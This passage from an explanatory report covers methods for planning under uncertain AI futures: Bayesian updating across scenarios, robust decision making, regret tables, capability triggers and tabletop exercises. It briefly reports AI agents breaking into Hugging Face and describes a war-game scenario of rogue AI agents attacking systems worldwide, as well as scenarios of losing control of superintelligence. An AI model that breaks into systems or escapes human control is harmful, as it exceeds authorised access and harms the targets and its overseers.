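The probability of the accelerating scenario doubles, and that of the slow scenario falls by about three quarters. The middle scenario's probability barely changes, because its 0.4 chance of a "yes" is close to the overall chance of 0.39. A "no" would also have changed the probabilities. The chances of a "no" under the slow, middle and accelerating scenarios are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so the scenarios' probabilities would have become 44%, 49% and 7%.

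The result is only as reliable as the numbers in the second row, which are usually somebody's judgement. If the chance of a yes under acceleration were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the accelerating scenario's probability would be 30% instead of 41%. Planners should agree on these numbers before they know whose favourite scenario will benefit.

Planners can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the same AI system then passes a second, very similar test, they learn very little, because a system that passed the first test would probably pass the second in any scenario. A planner who repeats the calculation anyway will raise the probability of the accelerating scenario to 61%.

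### When scenarios overlap or leave something out

Bayes' rule works in this form only if exactly one of the scenarios must be true. Most published sets don't meet that condition because they were written to show different dangers, not to cover every possible future without overlap.

If the planner adds a fourth scenario, in which AI causes widespread job losses, and gives it a 30% chance, the probabilities add up to 130%. Some futures are now counted twice, because jobs could also disappear under continued or accelerating progress. If the chance of a yes in the new scenario is 0.6, the same observation now gives the accelerating scenario a probability of 28% instead of 41%, even though nothing about AI has changed. Dividing by the total hides the mistake because it makes the final figures add up to 100%. The planner should either divide the original scenarios into versions with and without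 job losses, or treat job losses as a separate question.

A missing scenario is harder to deal with. Suppose the three original scenarios together deserve only 80%, and the other 20% belongs to a scenario nobody has described. To finish the calculation, the planner needs the chance of a yes in that scenario, which nobody can estimate because the scenario hasn't been written. If the chance is 0.9, the accelerating scenario ends up at 26%, and if it is 0.05, at 40%.

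Planners can still compare the listed scenarios with each other when the set is incomplete. After the observation, acceleration goes from two thirds as likely as a slowdown to a little over five times as likely, whatever the undescribed future contains. Planners can therefore report how much the likelihood of each scenario has changed relative to the others, but shouldn't present the results as the probabilities of what will happen.

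The planner should also treat a very low total in the product row as a sign that the whole set of scenarios may be wrong. If an observation had only a 1% to 3% chance in every scenario, the rule would still scale those small numbers up to percentages that look reasonable. This is roughly what happened when the time horizon exceeded all four of the OECD's scenarios. A mechanical update would have moved belief towards Progress Accelerates and kept its mistaken starting point.

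## How can anyone plan while several AI futures remain possible?

A planner has to set next year's budget even though all of the scenarios may be wrong. The planner can look for a robust plan rather than try to predict which future is coming. A robust plan does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is the best in none of them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) described a method for finding such plans and called it robust decision making.

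Planners usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it. In a later summary of the method, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways this goes wrong. People may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or they may agree on a forecast and choose a plan that fails when the forecast does. Robust decision making starts with the plan instead:

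1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways in which actions might lead to results, and the measures by which they would judge those results. They don't have to agree on which measure matters most.
2. A computer runs a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for what the failures have in common.
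4. The planners revise the plan to deal with those failures, compare it with the alternatives and run it again.

They stop when they can accept the weaknesses that remain. In the 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues applied this method to global economic development and the environment, judging the results by four sets of values. Fixed strategies, from "Stay the Course" to "Crash Effort", all proved fragile. The strategy that held up set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost became too high. The team then asked colleagues to invent surprises that might make it fail.

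A water agency in Southern California used the method for a real decision. Its 2005 plan ignored climate change, so RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. Lempert and colleagues report that it cost at least 20% more than expected in about 120 of them. Costs were this high only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the underground reservoirs, and climate change cut imported water more than expected. If the agency kept the same plan but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acted whenever the gap passed a set limit, the number of costly futures fell to about 30. The agency adopted this version along with more recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25.

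The count of 25 failures in 200 futures depends on which futures the analysts chose to run, so it doesn't mean the plan has a 12.5% chance of failing. The description of when the plan fails is more useful, because the agency can use it to decide what to watch for.

RAND also used the method in 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that this assumption was one of the two that mattered most. If Congress instead covered almost any share of the uninsured losses, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed the guarantee, and RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

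### Has anyone tried this on AI policy?

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, suggests using robust decision making for AI governance. Its author knew of nobody doing so, and there are no results to report yet.

One likely reason is that engineers broadly agree on how rain becomes drinking water, but there is no accepted model of how a law changes AI development. Analysts can partly work around this by running a plan through several rival models. For example, they could vary the exponents in the research equation described earlier and see whether a proposed safety law would take effect before AI began to improve itself rapidly. According to the proposal, however, if many think tanks test their plans on versions of the same model, they will all miss the same failures, and most of them probably lack the staff time for this testing.

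The British government recommends a similar process, done by hand. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), departments should test a plan against each scenario, note where it fails and look for changes that help in several. This takes little effort and can expose an obvious weakness. But the water plan failed only under a particular combination of three conditions, and five scenarios would include such a combination only by luck.

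### A regret table

Planners can compare a few plans across a few scenarios on paper by calculating each plan's regret. A plan's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result any available plan would achieve in that scenario.

Suppose a government can wait, prepare heavily for advanced AI now, or prepare in stages. The table gives invented payoffs, with the regret in brackets.

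| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | −20 (28) | 28 |
| Prepare heavily now | 2 (8) | 6 (1) | 8 (0) | 8 |
| Prepare in stages | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 2 (6) | 6 |

If progress accelerates, heavy preparation gains 8 and waiting loses 20, so the regret of waiting is 28. A planner who wants to minimize the maximum regret will prepare in stages.

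Another cautious rule is to compare only each plan's worst payoff. This rule ranks the last two plans equally, since both have a worst payoff of 2. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models (2025)*, which reviews methods for climate economics, describes the rule as often too conservative.

Neither rule uses probabilities, which can lead to strange choices if one scenario is very unlikely. Suppose the chances are 80% for a slowdown, 19% for continued progress and 1% for acceleration. Waiting then has the highest expected payoff, at about 8.6, compared with 7.0 for preparing in stages and 2.8 for preparing heavily. Someone who trusts these probabilities could fairly object that the regret rule lets a 1% scenario determine the choice. A defender of the rule could reply that under deep uncertainty nobody has good grounds for putting the chance of acceleration at 1%.

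The planner may not need to know the exact chance of acceleration. If the other two scenarios keep their relative chances, staged preparation becomes better than waiting once the chance of acceleration passes about 8%, and heavy preparation becomes better than staged preparation at about 41%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 35% can therefore agree on staged preparation. New evidence can change the choice. In the worked update from the previous section, one observation raised the chance of acceleration from 20% to 41%. With these payoffs, staged preparation has the highest expected value before the observation (6.0, against 5.2 for heavy preparation), and heavy preparation has the highest afterwards (6.5, against 4.9 for staged preparation).

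Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding a plan it rejects can change which of the other plans it selects. Suppose an official proposes a drastic ban on AI development with payoffs of −5, 0 and 14. Its largest regret is 15, so the government rejects it. But the ban's 14 is now the best payoff under acceleration, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 12. The largest regret of heavy preparation stays at 8, so the rule now selects heavy preparation.

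Much of the dispute is about the payoffs. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If advanced AI arrives early and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe, whereas experts and testing facilities would still be useful if it arrived late. But early regulation can favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, hold back open-source work and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. People who stress these drawbacks would give heavy preparation a payoff below 2 if progress slows.

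Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that depend on one. Their first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, monitoring of trends and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if advanced AI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

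American policymakers have shown interest in the first group. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part in a meeting about "no regrets" actions. The phrase is slightly too strong, since even expertise costs money that a government could have spent on something else.

### Signposts and triggers

A government that prepares in stages needs to know when to start the next one. It can watch a signpost, an event or measurement that is evidence for one scenario over another. It can also choose a trigger, the value of the signpost at which it will act. The water agency's signpost was the gap between supply and demand, and its trigger was the limit it had set for that gap.

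Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for revising longer timelines: AI systems that complete several-week software projects without help, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research.

As written, both leave room for argument. A usable version of the first would specify how many projects, how often the AI must succeed, who checks the work and by what date. For example, a government could agree to review its plans if an independent evaluator reports that an AI system completed half of 50 unpublished projects, each of which had taken a professional at least two weeks. No such test is ready, since METR's current tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours.

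Test scores make poor triggers because they become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, a set of expert-level questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so a higher score is now weak evidence of greater ability. Some of the improvement on such tests may also come from models having seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that evaluators keep secret and refresh often.

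They also want people outside the AI companies to run those tests, with good reason. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians learned only when OpenAI announced a model's score. Meta's entry in a public ranking was a specially tuned model that differed substantially from the version it released. The second trigger is harder for outsiders to measure, because only the companies can see how much of their research AI is doing. A company that publishes this figure when others don't risks attracting regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a common way of measuring it, perhaps with the government's help.

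Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already set triggers for themselves, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). One of these triggers took effect in September 2026, when OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

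But a company that sets its own trigger can remove it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mengesha also finds that the companies' triggers are based on internal conditions and address each hazard separately. For instance, none covers a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety controls.

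### Should a trigger be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues warn that a triggered indicator should start a reassessment, not automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people can't specify the right threshold far in advance, will argue about what it means when AI crosses it, and will need to fit the response to circumstances that nobody foresaw.

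Mengesha wants firmer commitments from companies and governments, because if each waits to see what the others do in a crisis, all of them may do too little. In experiments where players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapses when they don't know exactly where the danger threshold lies, even if they all want to cooperate. Mengesha proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also deposit money and lose it if they failed to act.

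Nobody has built this registry, and Mengesha explains why companies might resist it. Vague plans leave them free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. A badly set trigger also causes problems, because false alarms make people stop listening and late alarms let the harm build up.

Each position is reasonable for some kinds of action. A government can safely let an alarm automatically trigger a meeting, a doubling of the number of tests or a demand for information from a company, because it loses little if the alarm is false. Letting an alarm automatically trigger an order to shut down data centres would be reckless.

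### What if there is no time to react?

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and wants it in force before AI can complete a year of skilled work, or about 2,000 hours. The table compares a trigger at 80 hours (two working weeks) with one at 16 hours.

| Growth of the time horizon | Time left after 80 hours | Time left after 16 hours |
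|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 89 days | 14 months | 20 months |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less time | 15 months | 21 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33 months | 49 months |

The later trigger fails in two of the four cases and barely works in a third. The earlier trigger works in all four, though if progress stopped at 20 hours, it would have produced a law that nobody needed yet. It is also too late to adopt the earlier trigger now, because the horizon had already reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. A government that accepted these numbers would have to start on the law immediately.

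Secrecy can shorten the warning further. The LessWrong proposal notes that if everyone involved has a reason to hide what they know, a signpost may become visible only when it is time to act. Planners would then have to prepare for many scenarios that never happen.

The best answer to this objection is to do the slow preparation before any trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues suggest different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can demonstrably do, even before a company releases the system. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can wait for measurable job losses, but governments need to start work on the systems that deliver it sooner, because better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. Once these systems exist, a government can expand them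 within weeks.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, since on the shortest credible timelines even work that starts now might not be finished in time.

### Role-play exercises

People can also practise making decisions under time pressure. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each exercise presents an acute crisis that is also a signpost towards a future transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

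*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack around the world. The players must assess what the attack means for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response to the president. The premise seemed more exotic in October 2025 than it did after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although that was an attack on one company.

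RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part. Each run lasted two hours and had about 13 players, for a combined playing time of more than 1,400 hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

The main product of a scenario exercise is a list of things a government would want to have ready. After the "Viral Uplift" scenario, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, proposed monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, improving biological surveillance and early warning, and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence work. They also wrote playbooks for using these measures in a crisis.

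Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, focuses on the race that might precede such a crisis. Players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races made the situation less stable. They also reported that players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain, and that protecting AI systems from theft was crucial.

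Role-playing exercises are good at exposing practical gaps, such as a decision that no agency has the authority to make. They are weaker evidence of what real governments would do, because the designers decide how the crisis starts and which moves are possible, and players don't have to face voters afterwards. If most games of Intelligence Rising turn into an AI race, that may be partly because the people who wrote the rules were worried about one.

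### Planning backwards: *AI 2040*

Backcasting, the method behind normative scenarios, works backwards from a desired future, whereas the approach described so far starts with a plan and looks for futures that break it. The British government also recommends backcasting to its departments.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed attempt to plan for superintelligence while several futures remain possible. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe its "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. They do predict what would happen if governments adopted it.

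In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two sides also deliberately accept that each could destroy the other's computing power. The scenario compares Plan A with four other possible US responses.

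The *AI 2040* team argues that most AI policy proposals look worse once someone tries to write a detailed, believable story in which the proposal succeeds. The story may show that the policy depends on an unlikely event or has an unpleasant side effect. Few people test their own ideas this way because they might not like the result, and *AI 2040* deserves credit for trying. It also returns to the long slowdown that the team tried and failed to write for *AI 2027*.

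Plan A rests on several contestable assumptions. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years. It doesn't expect the leading company to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself, and it thinks people would lose control of the resulting systems if the race continued. Even if the companies kept control, it expects that a tiny group of people would end up with enormous power. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first assumption, and without it most of the case for a ten-year delay would fail.

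Politics may be the weakest part of Plan A. Tóth Csaba, a reader who otherwise admired the work, commented under the announcement that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028. They would have to believe in a race to superintelligence and see relations with China mainly as part of that race, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. Tóth also asked why the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, since it has the legal means and angry voters might demand it. This is a serious gap because Plan A depends on open research by many private companies, and a government that had just seized the technology for national security would be unlikely to publish it.

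A backward plan shows that a route to the desired future may exist, but not how likely anyone is to complete it. To judge whether Plan A is robust, planners would also have to ask what its downsides would be if superintelligence were 40 years away, and which parts would still work if China refused to sign. Some parts might hold up in both cases, such as better ways of checking what is happening inside data centres, which would be useful under many agreements.

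### Have AI scenarios changed any policy?

Governments certainly use AI scenarios. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop with a think tank for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures that they discussed:

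| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, mostly under its users' control | People gradually lose influence | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
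| One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

The table shows which responses suit more than one scenario. International cooperation suits the last three, and stronger cyber defences would help in nearly every scenario. Promoting adoption makes sense if AI stalls, but it could worsen the loss of human influence in the second scenario. The participants recommended promoting reliable AI while identifying areas, such as nuclear launch decisions, where governments may need to limit its use. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing now, including for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

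Documented cases of AI scenarios changing policy, rather than only producing recommendations, are hard to find. The account of the Canadian workshop mentions no law, budget or programme that the government changed because of it. The same is true of the British scenarios, which the government's chief scientific adviser hopes departments will use as a shared baseline, and of RAND's exercises.

Some changes may not be publicly known, since security officials rarely publish their plans and a minister may act on an exercise years later without mentioning it. The water agency's case is good evidence because the agency had a written plan, the analysis showed where that plan failed, and the agency adopted a different one. A government department could produce similar evidence by writing down its AI policy before a scenario exercise and then publishing what it changed and why.
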